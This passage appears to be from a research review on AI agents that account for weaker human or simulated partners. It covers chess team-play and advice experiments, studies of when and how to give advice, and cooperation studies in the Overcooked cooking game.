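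These results rule out the explanation that the new seniors are just better at chess. The last row of the table shows that a weaker engine is not always a better partner than Leela, even if it is closer to the junior's level. When the senior was another copy of the junior, the team lost heavily in both games. A good senior has to find stronger moves than its partner would and also allow for what its partner will miss.

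A variant of Attuned shows the trade-off between strength and compatibility. Hamade and colleagues trained it only on Leela's moves from the team games, not Maia's. It scored 36.5% in ordinary chess against Leela, far above the standard version. In tag team it scored 52%, compared with the standard version's 55%, although it had four times as many games to learn from. The researchers suspect that learning Maia's moves makes Attuned search partly through lines that a weak player would choose, much as Tree does.

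A superhuman brain may add little if it does not account for its hand's limits. Maia without a brain scored 40% against the team of Leela and Maia, so Leela's instructions turned an even contest into one of 60 to 40. Tree's team beat Leela's team by the same 60 to 40. If scores against different opponents can be compared in this way, replacing Leela with Tree helped the hand about as much as adding Leela had. A brain no better than its hand did harm, since Maia scored 27.5% with another Maia as its brain, well below the 40% it scored alone.

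### Helping and tricking

The researchers next used Leela to estimate how much chance of winning each player lost per move in tag team. These estimates may understate Leela's own losses. Tree lost 1.91 percentage points per move, while the opposing Leela lost 1.15. But the junior on Tree's team lost 3.57 points per move, while the identical junior on Leela's team lost 4.46. Tree's own moves were therefore 0.76 points worse than Leela's, but its junior's moves were 0.89 points better than those of Leela's junior, which left Tree's team slightly ahead.

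Expector made a better trade-off. Its moves were only 0.21 points worse than Leela's, and the gap between the juniors was 0.84 points. Attuned's moves were 0.26 points worse than Leela's, and the gap was 0.42. For all three, the gap between the juniors widened as their positions got closer to a win. A junior can lose much more through bad moves in a winning position than in a lost one.

Two copies of the same network can differ in performance because one makes fewer mistakes or because the other makes more. Hamade and colleagues distinguish three effects a senior can have. Tricking means the opposing junior makes a larger error on the next move. Helping means the senior's own junior makes a smaller error on its team's next move, after the opponents have replied. An indirect effect appears only later, for example when an early decision leads to a type of position that suits the junior.

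Comparing the two juniors' errors directly would be misleading, because the better team reaches winning positions more often and these offer different opportunities for mistakes. The researchers therefore compared each junior's errors after a senior's move with the same junior's errors after a move by another junior. For indirect effects, they compared the two juniors at moments when neither of the two preceding half-moves had come from a senior. The results are in percentage points of winning chances:

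| Effect | Tree | Expector | Attuned | Leela, in the same games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking | 0.54 | 1.38 | 0.25 | −0.27 to −0.01 |
| Helping, if the opposing junior moved in between | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| Helping, if the opposing senior moved in between | 0.46 | 1.88 | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.20 |
| Indirect effect, relative to Leela | 0.56 | −0.18 | 0.37 | – |

Expector has by far the largest immediate effects and no beneficial indirect effect, as expected, since it looks only two half-moves ahead. It helps its own junior three times as much when Leela makes the move in between. The researchers think this is because Expector tends to set a trap whenever the opposing junior is about to move. Attuned shows some tricking, but its figures are too close to Leela's to show clear helping.

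Tree and Attuned benefit more from reaching suitable positions than from the effect of any single move. The researchers had both seniors choose a move in every position that either team had met. In positions from the games of Leela's team, Maia's error averaged 3.60 points after a move by Leela and 3.89 after a move by Tree. In positions from the games of Tree's team, the averages were 4.50 and 4.85. Replacing Leela's move with Tree's added about 0.3 points, whereas switching from the positions of Leela's team to those of Tree's team added at least 0.9, whichever senior moved. Expector's moves caused errors of about the same size in both sets, 4.47 and 4.39.

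To test how much of Expector's success depends on having a weak opponent to exploit, the researchers built two restricted versions. One considers only the opposing team's next move, so it can only trick the weak opponent. The other assumes that Leela always plays the opposing move, so it can only help its partner. The tricking version scored 62.5% and the helping version 57%, compared with 66.5% for the full program. Tricking is probably easier because the opponent moves immediately, whereas helping a partner requires planning around an opponent's reply.

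For collaboration outside games, 57% is the more relevant result, because a doctor who works with a diagnostic program, for example, has no weak opponent whose mistakes make up for her own. The tricking version's 62.5% is a rough indication of how much an opponent can gain from the same kind of model.

In Hand and Brain, the researchers compared the move the hand made with the move it would have chosen if the brain hadn't named a piece. Tree's intended move matched the hand's own choice in 60% of positions, compared with 44% for Leela. The hand had to switch to another piece and then chose a move the brain hadn't intended in 14% of positions with Tree and 21% with Leela. Each of these misunderstandings lowered winning chances by about 2 points. When the hand switched and did find the intended move, winning chances rose by 4.3 points with Tree and 5.4 with Leela.

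Only Expector's instructions made the hand's moves better on average, by 0.3 points. Leela's made almost no difference, and Tree's made them 0.22 points worse, although Tree had the best results. The exact size of these averages is doubtful, because the figures for the separate cases, weighted by how often each occurred, would imply small gains for both Leela and Tree. Tree's advantage again seems to come from the positions it reached. On its own, the hand would have lost 3.29 points per move in the positions Tree's team faced and 3.75 in those Leela's team faced. The opponents also made larger errors after Tree's successful corrections, losing 4.8 points on their next move compared with 3.8 after Leela's.

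### When the model of the partner is wrong

Each of these seniors used or trained with exactly the junior that it later played with. Hamade and colleagues then gave them other partners. They first built a second set of seniors for the Maia network of 1900-rated players and swapped the juniors:

| Game and senior | Built for 1100, played with 1900 | Built for 1900, played with 1100 |
|---|---|---|
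| Tag team, Tree | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Tag team, Expector | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| Tag team, Attuned | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Hand and Brain, Tree | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| Hand and Brain, Expector | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| Hand and Brain, Attuned | 37.5% | 54.0% |

Seniors built for a stronger junior than they got still beat Leela's team every time, but those built for a weaker one lost in three cases out of six, sometimes badly. The researchers hypothesize that a senior built for 1100-rated players makes inferior moves to set traps, which leaves its team worse off if the opposing junior doesn't fall for them. A senior built for 1900-rated players sets fewer traps, and missing a chance to trick a weaker player doesn't directly hurt its team.

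Part of the asymmetry may arise because weaker juniors make more mistakes, so any senior that allows for mistakes has more to gain with them. This can't explain why three of the seniors did worse than Leela, which makes no allowance for its partner. If the asymmetry also holds for people, a system that is unsure of its partner's skill should err on the side of overestimating it.

Two players of the same rating may also need different partners. The researchers tested this with models of individual Lichess players, which are Maia networks trained further on one person's games. The first two players were rated 1650 and 1950. When Expector used the general network for 1900-rated players, it scored 57% with the 1650 player's model as its partner and 53% with the 1950 player's. When it used each partner's own model instead, its scores rose to 68% and 66.5%. Tree gained nothing from searching with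 the individual models. Its score fell from 52.5% to 51.5% with the 1650 player's model, and from 52% to 46.5% with the 1950 player's, which was worse than Leela.

A larger test used models of 23 players rated between 1400 and 1900, and gave Expector the general Maia network nearest to each player's rating. Expector's median win share was 53.3%. Over 3,000 games with each model, it was significantly better than Leela with 18 of them, and the results for the other five were inconclusive. Chance alone would produce about one success in 23 tests at the 5% level, so the advantage is real, but it is small. Expector's lead over an even score was 3.3 points when it knew only the junior's approximate rating, a fifth of its 16.5-point lead when it knew the junior exactly.

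Accounting for individual habits improved Carlson's predictions only slightly, but giving Expector the individual player's model raised its win share by 11 to 13.5 points. Small differences between players may matter a great deal to a partner if they determine which tempting mistakes each player makes. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, however, because Expector had a perfect copy of the individual model, and even the best model of a real person is far from perfect.

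The seniors scored below 50% when paired with a different kind of junior from the one they were built for. The researchers weakened Stockfish by letting it examine only 25 positions per move, so that it played about as well as the 1100 network but chose very different moves. Expector and Attuned, both built for Maia, each scored 44% with this junior. In the opposite test, an Expector built for the weakened Stockfish scored 43.5% with Maia, and the corresponding Attuned scored 48.5%. When paired with the weakened Stockfish, the Expector built for it scored 55%, but the Attuned trained with it scored only 51%.

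McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's point about two doctors with equal success rates applies here. The two juniors lost equally often but went wrong in different positions, so a partner that protected one from its usual mistakes did not help the other. The score of 44% also means that allowing for the wrong mistakes is worse than allowing for none, since Leela, which assumes that its partner will play as Leela would, did better than a senior with a detailed but inaccurate model of its partner.

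Any system that adapts to people using a simulated person can become a worse partner if the simulation has the right average skill but makes the wrong errors. Average results won't reveal the problem, since both juniors had the same strength.

### What changes if the junior is a person

Every junior in these experiments was a program, and Hamade and colleagues name tests with human players as the natural next step. The juniors closest to real people were the models of the 23 individual players, which are variants of Maia. These models probably resemble the general network more than the people do, so 53.3% may be too optimistic for a human partner of roughly known strength.

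It may also be too pessimistic, because a person can reason about why her partner made a choice, and Maia can't. If the brain says "rook", Maia only rules out moves by other pieces. A human hand who knows that the instruction comes from a superhuman engine will ask what a rook could do here, and may find a move she would never have considered. For a partner who reasons like this, Leela's surprising instructions are more useful than they were to Maia, and Tree's familiar ones may be less useful. In tag team, a person can also try to guess the plan behind her partner's last move, while the Maia networks used as juniors don't treat that move as a hint.

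People also change during a partnership. They learn what their partner tends to do, and they may get better at following up its moves or stop checking them. Maia's policy didn't change during the experiments, so the ranking of Leela and the three seniors could be different for human juniors, and it could change again with practice. The basic principle that a move's value depends on who has to continue the game seems most likely to hold for human juniors too, because Hamade and colleagues demonstrated it in several ways and it doesn't depend on any detail of Maia.

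Later work with programs supports that logic. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) formed a team from Maia and a Leela network of similar strength and let a manager choose between their moves whenever they disagreed. One manager was a strong version of Stockfish, which would have scored 94% against the same opponent if it had chosen its own moves. As a manager, it brought the team to about 50% at best, hardly more than the 48% it achieved when looking only one half-move ahead. A network that learned to manage only from game results, and didn't see which moves the two players proposed, reached 54%.

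Shoresh and Loewenstein use the "curse of knowledge" to explain why the engine's strength helps so little. The engine evaluates each proposed move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, even though the two weaker players will play it. Leela makes the same mistake when it plays as a senior. However, the result holds only for teammates of about equal strength. When the team included a stronger Leela, Stockfish was the better manager.

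People have taken the junior role in at least one study, but with a much weaker senior partner. For *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) recruited 21 chess club members to play Hand and Brain with a Maia that played at a rating of 1500. The participants' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200, so Maia was the stronger partner for some and the weaker one for others. Each participant played a full game against a computer opponent of about their own strength, and chose before every move whether to be the hand or the brain.

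The study can't show whether Maia was a skill-compatible partner, because nobody played the same games alone or with Leela for comparison. It is more informative about how human partners differ from simulated ones. Participants mostly kept the role they had, but their choices depended on how good they thought the program was, which half of the task seemed harder, and how much they wanted to influence the game. Many felt that naming the piece gave them more control than making the move. Across more than 1,100 decisions to stay or switch, moves tended to be weaker after a switch. Switching may have disrupted the player's thinking, or players may have switched when the position was already difficult.

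The experiments used Maia as the junior, so they did not capture a human partner's opinion of the senior or wish to be in charge. A senior that gets good results from a passive hand might irritate a person who would rather be the brain, and a person who distrusts the senior might ignore the hints in its instructions.

Narayanan and colleagues have since tested on 20 players whether advice that expects human mistakes helps real people, but giving a player advice is different from making moves as their partner. The Maia team's website, Maia Chess' *platform v0*, offers Hand and Brain to the public and could in principle supply many games with human partners. The argument about skill-compatibility still needs a direct comparison in which people play some games with Leela and others with Tree or Expector, without knowing which partner they have.

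## Does advice that expects human mistakes help real players?

A strong partner in a team game can repair some of its junior partner's mistakes on later turns, but a program that suggests only a single move can't, because the player must handle everything that follows on her own. Narayanan and colleagues worked out what a program should recommend in that situation and tested the answer, first in simulated games and then with 20 chess players.

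### One piece of advice per game

Suppose an engine's top move is worth 0.90 to a player who finds the right follow-up and 0.20 to one who doesn't. (These numbers are invented.) A player who finds it 30% of the time can expect 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.41. A quieter move is worth 0.65 with the right follow-up, which she finds 80% of the time, and 0.45 without it, so she can expect 0.61. The engine's move is therefore worse for her by 0.20, even though it would be better by 0.25 if she always found the right follow-up.

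The engine's move becomes better advice as she improves. If she finds its follow-up with probability *p*, it is worth 0.20 + 0.70*p*, which exceeds the quieter move's 0.61 once *p* is above about 59%. Improvement would probably raise the quieter move's value too, but never above 0.65, so the engine's move is the better advice whenever *p* is at least about 65%.

The general rule relies on Q^π_H(*s*, *a*), the expected result of move *a* in position *s* if the player makes all the later moves herself, according to her policy π_H. If the program may replace only one of her moves, the best advice is the move for which this value is highest. Let V^π_H(*s*) be the expected result if the program stays silent. It is the average of Q^π_H over the moves she might choose, weighted by how likely she is to choose them. The gain from advice is

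Δ(*s*, *a*) = Q^π_H(*s*, *a*) − V^π_H(*s*)

Suppose that, without advice, the player in the example would choose the quieter move 30% of the time, the engine's move 10% of the time, and a third move, worth 0.40, the remaining 60%. Giving no advice is then worth 0.3 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.6 × 0.40, or about 0.46. Compared with that, recommending the quieter move gains 0.15 and recommending the engine's move loses 0.05, so an adviser that could only pass on the engine's choice should say nothing.

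The gain Δ also determines when to give the advice. A perfect player always chooses the move with the highest value, so Δ is never above zero for her. An ordinary player's usual move is often not her best one, so advice can help her. If the program had the whole game in advance, it would give its only recommendation at the position with the largest Δ. In a real game, choosing when to give it is an optimal stopping problem, because the program has to decide without knowing which positions will come later. If it uses the recommendation on move 12, it can't prevent a serious mistake on move 30.

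### When more advice is on the way

Q^π_H is calculated as if the player gets no further help. If the program will advise her again, this value is too low for moves that are hard to follow up alone. The correct value would account for both her own moves and the program's future recommendations, but those recommendations depend on the same values, so the calculation is circular. Narayanan and colleagues avoid this by using Q^π_H anyway and intervening whenever Δ exceeds a threshold. The approximation gets worse as the threshold is lowered, because the program intervenes more often.

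Let *q* be the probability that the program supplies the follow-up on the next move and the player accepts it. In the example, the engine's move is worth 0.41 + 0.49*q* and the quieter move 0.61 + 0.04*q*. The engine's move is the better advice if *q* is above 44%, but a program that relies on Q^π_H will still recommend the quieter one.

If the estimates are exact and the opponent's habits don't change, every recommendation from the shortcut improves on the player's own choice, even if she gets no more help. Frequent advice of this kind therefore can't leave her worse off than no advice, but it may be far from the best advice she could get.

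### Half a million positions

Nobody knows a real player's π_H, so Narayanan and colleagues estimated it from data. They further trained a Leela network on 256 million positions from Lichess blitz games, with ratings between 400 and 2800 as an input. For each rating, the network predicts the moves people will play and the result they can expect. Their Valuemax method recommends the move with the highest expected result at the player's rating.

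The test of single recommendations used 100,000 positions at each of five ratings from 800 to 2400. In every position, it compared the move the human had played with Stockfish's choice and Valuemax's choice. The network then played 64 games from each resulting position, playing both sides at the player's rating. Valuemax's choice did best at all five ratings. Its lead over Stockfish's choice was more than 2 percentage points for 800-rated players and about 0.3 for 2400-rated players, who make fewer of the mistakes that Valuemax allows for.

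The researchers also simulated whole games with repeated interventions, 2,560 for each combination of method, threshold and rating. With 800-rated players, Valuemax did better than Stockfish even when interventions could replace half of their moves. With 2400-rated players, it did better only when they could replace up to about one move in 20. Stockfish's advice was better at every rating once interventions were frequent enough. This probably happens at a lower frequency for strong players because they need less help to carry out an engine's plan.

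Valuemax replaced about 5% of an 800-rated player's moves, and it intervened especially often when the enemy king was weak, so it does not simply choose quiet positions. Weak enemy kings were 19 percentage points more common in positions where it intervened than in those where it didn't. Beginners may need help to finish an attack that stronger players can finish alone, although the researchers note that the finding is only a correlation.

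An obvious weakness of the simulations is that the same network evaluated the moves for Valuemax and played out the games. If the network is wrong about the mistakes people make, Valuemax can recommend a bad move that still looks good in the simulations. The advice therefore needs to be tested with people.

### Twenty players, 600 games

Narayanan and colleagues recruited participants by advertising at local chess clubs. Seven had ratings between 800 and 1600 on a common scale, six between 1600 and 2000, and seven between 2000 and 2400. Each person played 30 games starting from mid-game positions, ten after a move by Valuemax, ten after a move by Stockfish and ten after a human move. They had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move, and they played against the network, set to the rating level of the position.

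At all ratings below 2000, players got significantly better results after Valuemax's moves than after Stockfish's or human moves. Valuemax led Stockfish by more than 35 percentage points at the lowest level, but their results did not differ at the highest level.

The 35-point lead is far larger than the 2 points in the simulations, mainly because the researchers chose positions that would make a difference visible. They used 100 positions, 20 from each rating level, in which they expected Valuemax's move to score at least 20 points more than both Stockfish's move and ordinary human play. A human study with random positions would have been impractical. If wins and losses are about equally common, it takes roughly 10,000 games per method to detect a 2-point difference reliably, and over 400,000 to detect a difference of 0.3 points. The human study therefore shows that a model can find positions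 where an engine's best move is bad advice for a club player. It doesn't show how often such positions occur, and the only estimates of the average benefit come from the simulations.

Choosing positions by their predicted advantage also tends to select those where the prediction is too optimistic, so the real leads should be below 20 points. The lead was below 20 points at the top level but much larger than predicted at the bottom, so selection can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that their simulations underestimate how much Stockfish's advice helps strong players and may overestimate how much it helps weak ones. The error for strong players is to be expected, because a network without search plays worse than the experts it imitates. Real experts can therefore make better use of Stockfish's move than the network predicts.

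The lack of a difference among the strongest players is also uncertain. The seven players rated above 2000 played about 70 games with each method, so the standard error of the difference between two methods is roughly 8 points. Valuemax could have been 10 points better for them without the study detecting it.

Another limitation is that participants in this study did not decide whether to take the advice. The recommended move was already on the board when the game began, because the researchers wanted to know how good the recommendations were if people followed them consistently. In an ordinary game, a player might refuse a strange engine move. But if she had already been thinking about the position for some time, she might understand the move more quickly than the participants, who saw the position for the first time with little time on their clocks. The set-up may therefore have made Stockfish's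 advice look worse than it would be in practice.

The choice of opponent probably favoured Valuemax too. Its values depend on the mistakes it expects from both players, so it may recommend a move because the opponent is likely to answer it badly. In the study, the opponent was the same network that predicted those mistakes. Some of the lead may therefore come from traps that a human opponent would have avoided, and the study doesn't separate this from help in finding good moves. In the team games of Hamade and colleagues, a program that could only exploit the opposing junior did better than one that could only help its own junior.

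### Advice that people only partly follow

In practice, people often reject a program's recommendations. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. The paper examines how a program should change its advice to account for people following only some of it.

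Their model has one new quantity, θ, which is the probability that the person follows any given recommendation. If π_alg is the policy that the program recommends and π_base is what the person does by default, her actual behaviour is

π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base

The result of this mixture can be worse than that of either policy alone. In an example from Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, a person knows a route to a good outcome. The program recommends a slightly better route through an unfamiliar situation, where she would take a wrong turn if left to herself. Her return is 0.50 if she ignores all the advice, 0.55 if she follows all of it, and only 0.275 if she follows half of it. She needs to follow at least 95% of the recommendations to do as well as she would without any. A chess player faces the same problem if she plays a sacrifice that the program recommends on move 20 and then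 overrules the program on move 21.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that there is no general limit to this harm. For any θ between 0 and 1, and for any loss, they can construct a problem in which advice designed for someone who always follows it does worse than no advice by at least that much. In chess, the loss can't exceed one point per game. The problem disappears if decisions don't affect each other, for example if a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients and decides once about each. Rejecting advice still wastes an opportunity, but following one recommendation doesn't make it dangerous to reject the next.

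The remedy is to compute the best recommendations for the person's actual willingness to follow advice, θ. This advice never does worse than her default policy, and its results never get worse as θ rises. The calculation resembles the one with *q* above, where the best advice switches from the quieter move to the engine's move at 44%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best recommendations always change in such steps, and that above some level of θ the best advice is the same as for someone who always follows it. As θ approaches zero, their method leads to the rule for a single intervention, because someone who follows a recommendation now will almost certainly play on alone afterward.

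The benefit of allowing for partial obedience depends on what the person does by default. In a simulated problem about when to repair a machine, advice that assumed full obedience lost up to 13% of the achievable return if the operator would otherwise never repair anything, and up to 4% with a more sensible operator. When the first operator's probability of following advice (θ) was above 0.88, the advice did not need to be adjusted for partial obedience.

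These results come from mathematics and simulations, and in the basic model people are equally likely to reject any recommendation. Real players would probably reject a queen sacrifice more often than a recapture. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also let θ, the probability that a person follows a recommendation, vary with the situation and the action, but a program would then have to learn which recommendations a particular person tends to reject.

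A program could also leave the choice of move to the player. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system that uses an AI agent's evaluations to narrow the set of actions a person chooses from. In chess, this could exclude blunders and let the player pick a move she knows how to follow up. But if the evaluations assumed perfect play afterwards, the system might exclude the quieter move from the example and keep the one she can't follow up correctly.

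### Choosing when to speak

A program can learn when to give advice as well as what to recommend. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023), Chen, Li and colleagues account for people following advice only some of the time and let the program withhold advice, so that it learns to give it only at critical moments. The largest test of selective advice with people comes from criminal justice rather than chess. For *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), Noti and Chen had 1,096 online participants estimate how likely defendants were to violate the terms of their pretrial release. Each participant judged 50 real cases with known outcomes and gave an estimate before seeing any advice.

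The program then either showed an algorithm's estimate or stayed silent. In one group, it had learned from earlier participants' estimates when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person. Other groups received advice always, never, at random times, or exactly when it was better than their own estimate. The linear score in the table is 1 minus the average error, and the quadratic score is 1 minus the average squared error:

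| Group | Right choice between advice and silence | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never advised | 52.5% | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| Advised at random times | 58.4% | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| Always advised | 42.0% | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| Advised at learned times | 74.1% | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Advised at ideal times | 100% | 0.653 | 0.825 |

Participants who received advice at the learned times did better than those who always received it, although they saw it in only 37% of cases. They were roughly as accurate as the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.60 and 0.80. The group with ideal timing clearly beat the algorithm.

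In the group with random timing, participants who happened to receive less advice were also more likely to follow it. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. They suspect that people get used to constant advice and begin to ignore it, but they didn't test this explanation. If the effect also occurs in chess, it would help Valuemax, which does best when interventions are rare.

There are good reasons not to apply this result directly to chess. The participants weren't judges, and each case was a separate decision, so nobody had to follow up on earlier advice. Most importantly, the algorithm was often less accurate than the person it advised, and a good program withheld its mistaken advice. Stockfish seldom has worse judgement than a club player, so a chess program should withhold advice for other reasons, for instance when the player would have found the move anyway or couldn't use it.

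Redundant advice might even do harm later if it makes people stop listening. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulate a user whose attention falls whenever the program tells her something she already knew and rises when its advice prevents a mistake. In their main example, she makes 91% of her decisions correctly with a program that plans for this, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. But if she makes the right decision in familiar situations only 80% of the time instead of always, the best program advises her constantly. The simulation assumes that redundant advice reduces attention, and it uses no data from people.

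Valuemax already avoids much redundant advice, because Δ is small when the player is likely to choose the best move herself. But it doesn't account for whether she will still be listening to its advice 20 moves later.

### Winning this game and playing better next year

All of these methods treat the player's habits as fixed, which can be a mistake if she wants to improve. The player in the example finds the engine's follow-up 30% of the time, so the program always recommends the quieter move. She never practises the difficult line, so a year later the quieter move may still be the better recommendation for her.

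Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each attempt at the engine's line raised her chance of finding the follow-up by 5 percentage points, starting from 30%. Over her first six attempts, she would score about 0.68 points less in total than if she had played the quieter move. From the seventh attempt the engine's line would be better, and by the thirteenth she would have made up the loss. A program that considers only the present game will never recommend accepting an early loss for later improvement, and it shouldn't for a player in the last round of a tournament. For someone who meets such positions every week, the difficult move may be the better advice.

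Nobody has tested Valuemax as a teacher, but there is evidence that showing people good moves can slow their learning. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a 12-week trial with chess-club members, which Poulidis describes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The trial had 216 participants, about half of them 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. They all trained against an engine set to their level. The program alerted them when a position contained an important opportunity, without naming the move, and after they moved it told them whether they had found the best one. One group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time, which was the only difference between the groups according to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*.

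The group without the help button improved by 64% and the group with it by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that a difference remained when the researchers retested the participants weeks later. Players with the button used it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last, although they knew it was bad for their learning. They also completed 24% fewer training games. The harm came from requests for help with problems that were difficult but within the player's reach. Help with trivial or hopeless problems made little difference.

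The trial doesn't show that AI help is worse than none, because both groups received alerts and feedback from the program. The button also revealed the objectively best move rather than the best one for that player, and players could press it whenever they liked. An adviser that gave advice rarely would probably do less damage. Still, a recommendation from Valuemax also spares the player the search for a move, and Valuemax doesn't distinguish problems she could solve with some effort from problems beyond her.

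Recommending the engine's move every time isn't the solution either. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied how 52,000 Lichess players used engine analysis after games over five years. Players who used it improved more, but this was because more motivated players chose to use it. After accounting for that, the researchers found that the analysis had no average effect on learning, and that stronger players benefited more than weaker ones. Computers seem to be more useful as opponents. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites research in which training with chess computers raised ratings by about 11 points a year, and notes that the computer replaced the opponent, not the player's own training.

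A teaching program therefore needs a different goal from Valuemax. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, selects puzzles for how much players learn from them. During a game, a program could use Δ to decide when to alert the player and leave her to find the move. It would also have to estimate whether she can find the move once she knows there is something to look for. A model trained on ordinary games can't provide this estimate, because players in those games get no such warning.

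## Do human-aware agents also work better outside chess?

A chess program that controls only some of its side's moves does better if it allows for what its weaker partner will do. The case for chess as a model system assumes that this also holds for other tasks that people share with machines. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption in a cooking game, a card game, a war game and simple classification tasks. Agents that ignored people's habits did badly in most of them, but training on human data wasn't always the best fix.

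### Why a strong opponent can be a poor partner

Ordinary chess is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. In such a game, a player can secure a certain result against every possible opponent. If u(π, σ) is her expected result when she follows policy π and her opponent follows σ, the best result she can guarantee is

V = max_π min_σ u(π, σ)

This formula evaluates each policy she could choose against the opponent's most damaging reply, then picks the policy with the best result. With that policy she scores at least V whatever her opponent does, and her opponent's mistakes can only help her. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself, in principle leads to such a policy.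 An engine can therefore learn to beat people without seeing a human game.

A guarantee of this kind helps little when both players share the result, because the worst thing a partner could do is usually disastrous. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) compares two small examples. In the competitive one, a program chooses an option that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, it chooses an option that could earn the team 8 points, but the team gets only 1 when the human partner makes a mistake.

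Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a red and a blue player score if they go to different green squares, one at the top of a grid and one at the bottom. One self-play run may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, and another may learn the reverse. Each pair always scores, but the red player from one run and the blue player from the other will head for the same square. If each run picks its convention at random, players from different runs will match half the time. In a task with five such choices, they would match on all five about once in 32 attempts.

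In the chess team games, the junior partner mostly failed by playing worse moves than its senior expected. Outside chess, partners often fail because they follow a different convention that is just as good.

### Self-play in a shared kitchen

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. The game has five kitchens that pose different problems. In one, the cooks have to get past each other in a ring-shaped corridor, and in another, neither can serve a soup alone.

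The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, split the games into two sets and trained a separate imitation model on each set. They trained a new agent with one model as its partner, then tested it with the other, which stood in for a human the agent had never played with.

Self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. They struggled to match even a plain imitation of human play when paired with the human stand-in, while the agent trained with a human model did much better. Part of this drop was unavoidable because the stand-in was a weaker cook than the self-play agents. But an agent trained directly with the stand-in scored far higher with it than the self-play agents did, so most of the loss came from poor coordination.

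The researchers then recruited 60 people and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that the advantage shrank because people adapt. In one small kitchen, self-play agents kept to a single route to the serving counter even when somebody stood in the way, and people learned to step aside. The imitation model couldn't learn to do this. Human juniors in chess might adapt to Leela in the same way.

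The self-play agents had some habits that were hard to work around. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited there for the next soup while the human filled the bottom one. In the ring-shaped corridor, they acted as if everyone would walk in one direction for each part of the task, and they kept bumping into people who didn't. The agent trained with a human model used both pots and often let the human choose the direction.

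A program that planned its actions with a human model did well when the model was exactly right. With a model learned from the other set of games, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse. The agent trained with an imperfect human model did better in this case, perhaps because it didn't depend on predicting every step.

The imitation model behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so these results may instead arise because practising with it prepares an agent for more situations, whether or not the model resembles people. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely. They proposed training one agent by self-play in many different kitchens, which might produce habits general enough to work with people.

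### Varied partners instead of human data

If variety is what matters, artificial partners could provide it without human data. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. The researchers trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved each at the start of training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. A new agent then learned to work with all 96 versions. The different starting points produced different conventions, and the early versions stood in for unskilled partners.

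In the study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a variety of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a human model, and participants preferred it as a partner. It also outscored the agent trained with a human model when each was paired with a model that imitates people.

The early versions were essential. The agent averaged 10.6 deliveries per game with an imitation model of people as its partner, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had practised only with fully trained partners. With partners that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Fictitious Co-Play therefore supports the finding from the chess experiments that a partner must be prepared for weak play, but contradicts their finding that the weak play has to be human.

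However, the human-trained agent in this comparison was trained with little human data. The researchers recorded five games between people in each kitchen and used only half of that data to build its training partner. A single imitation model also misses much of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how the two cooks divided the work in human games and in games played by such models, and found that in three kitchens the models reproduced only part of the human range. This is a problem both for agents that train with imitation models and for researchers who use these models as test partners.

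*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches again with human players and, contrary to Strouse and colleagues, found that human data gave better results, especially in a new and more complicated kitchen. To try to capture more of the range of human play, the researchers also trained one network to summarise each recorded game as a few numbers describing a player's style, and another to act in any style given by such numbers. Drawing new numbers for every training game gave them an unlimited supply of partners. This improved agents whether the recorded games came from people or from artificial agents, so variety and human data can be combined.

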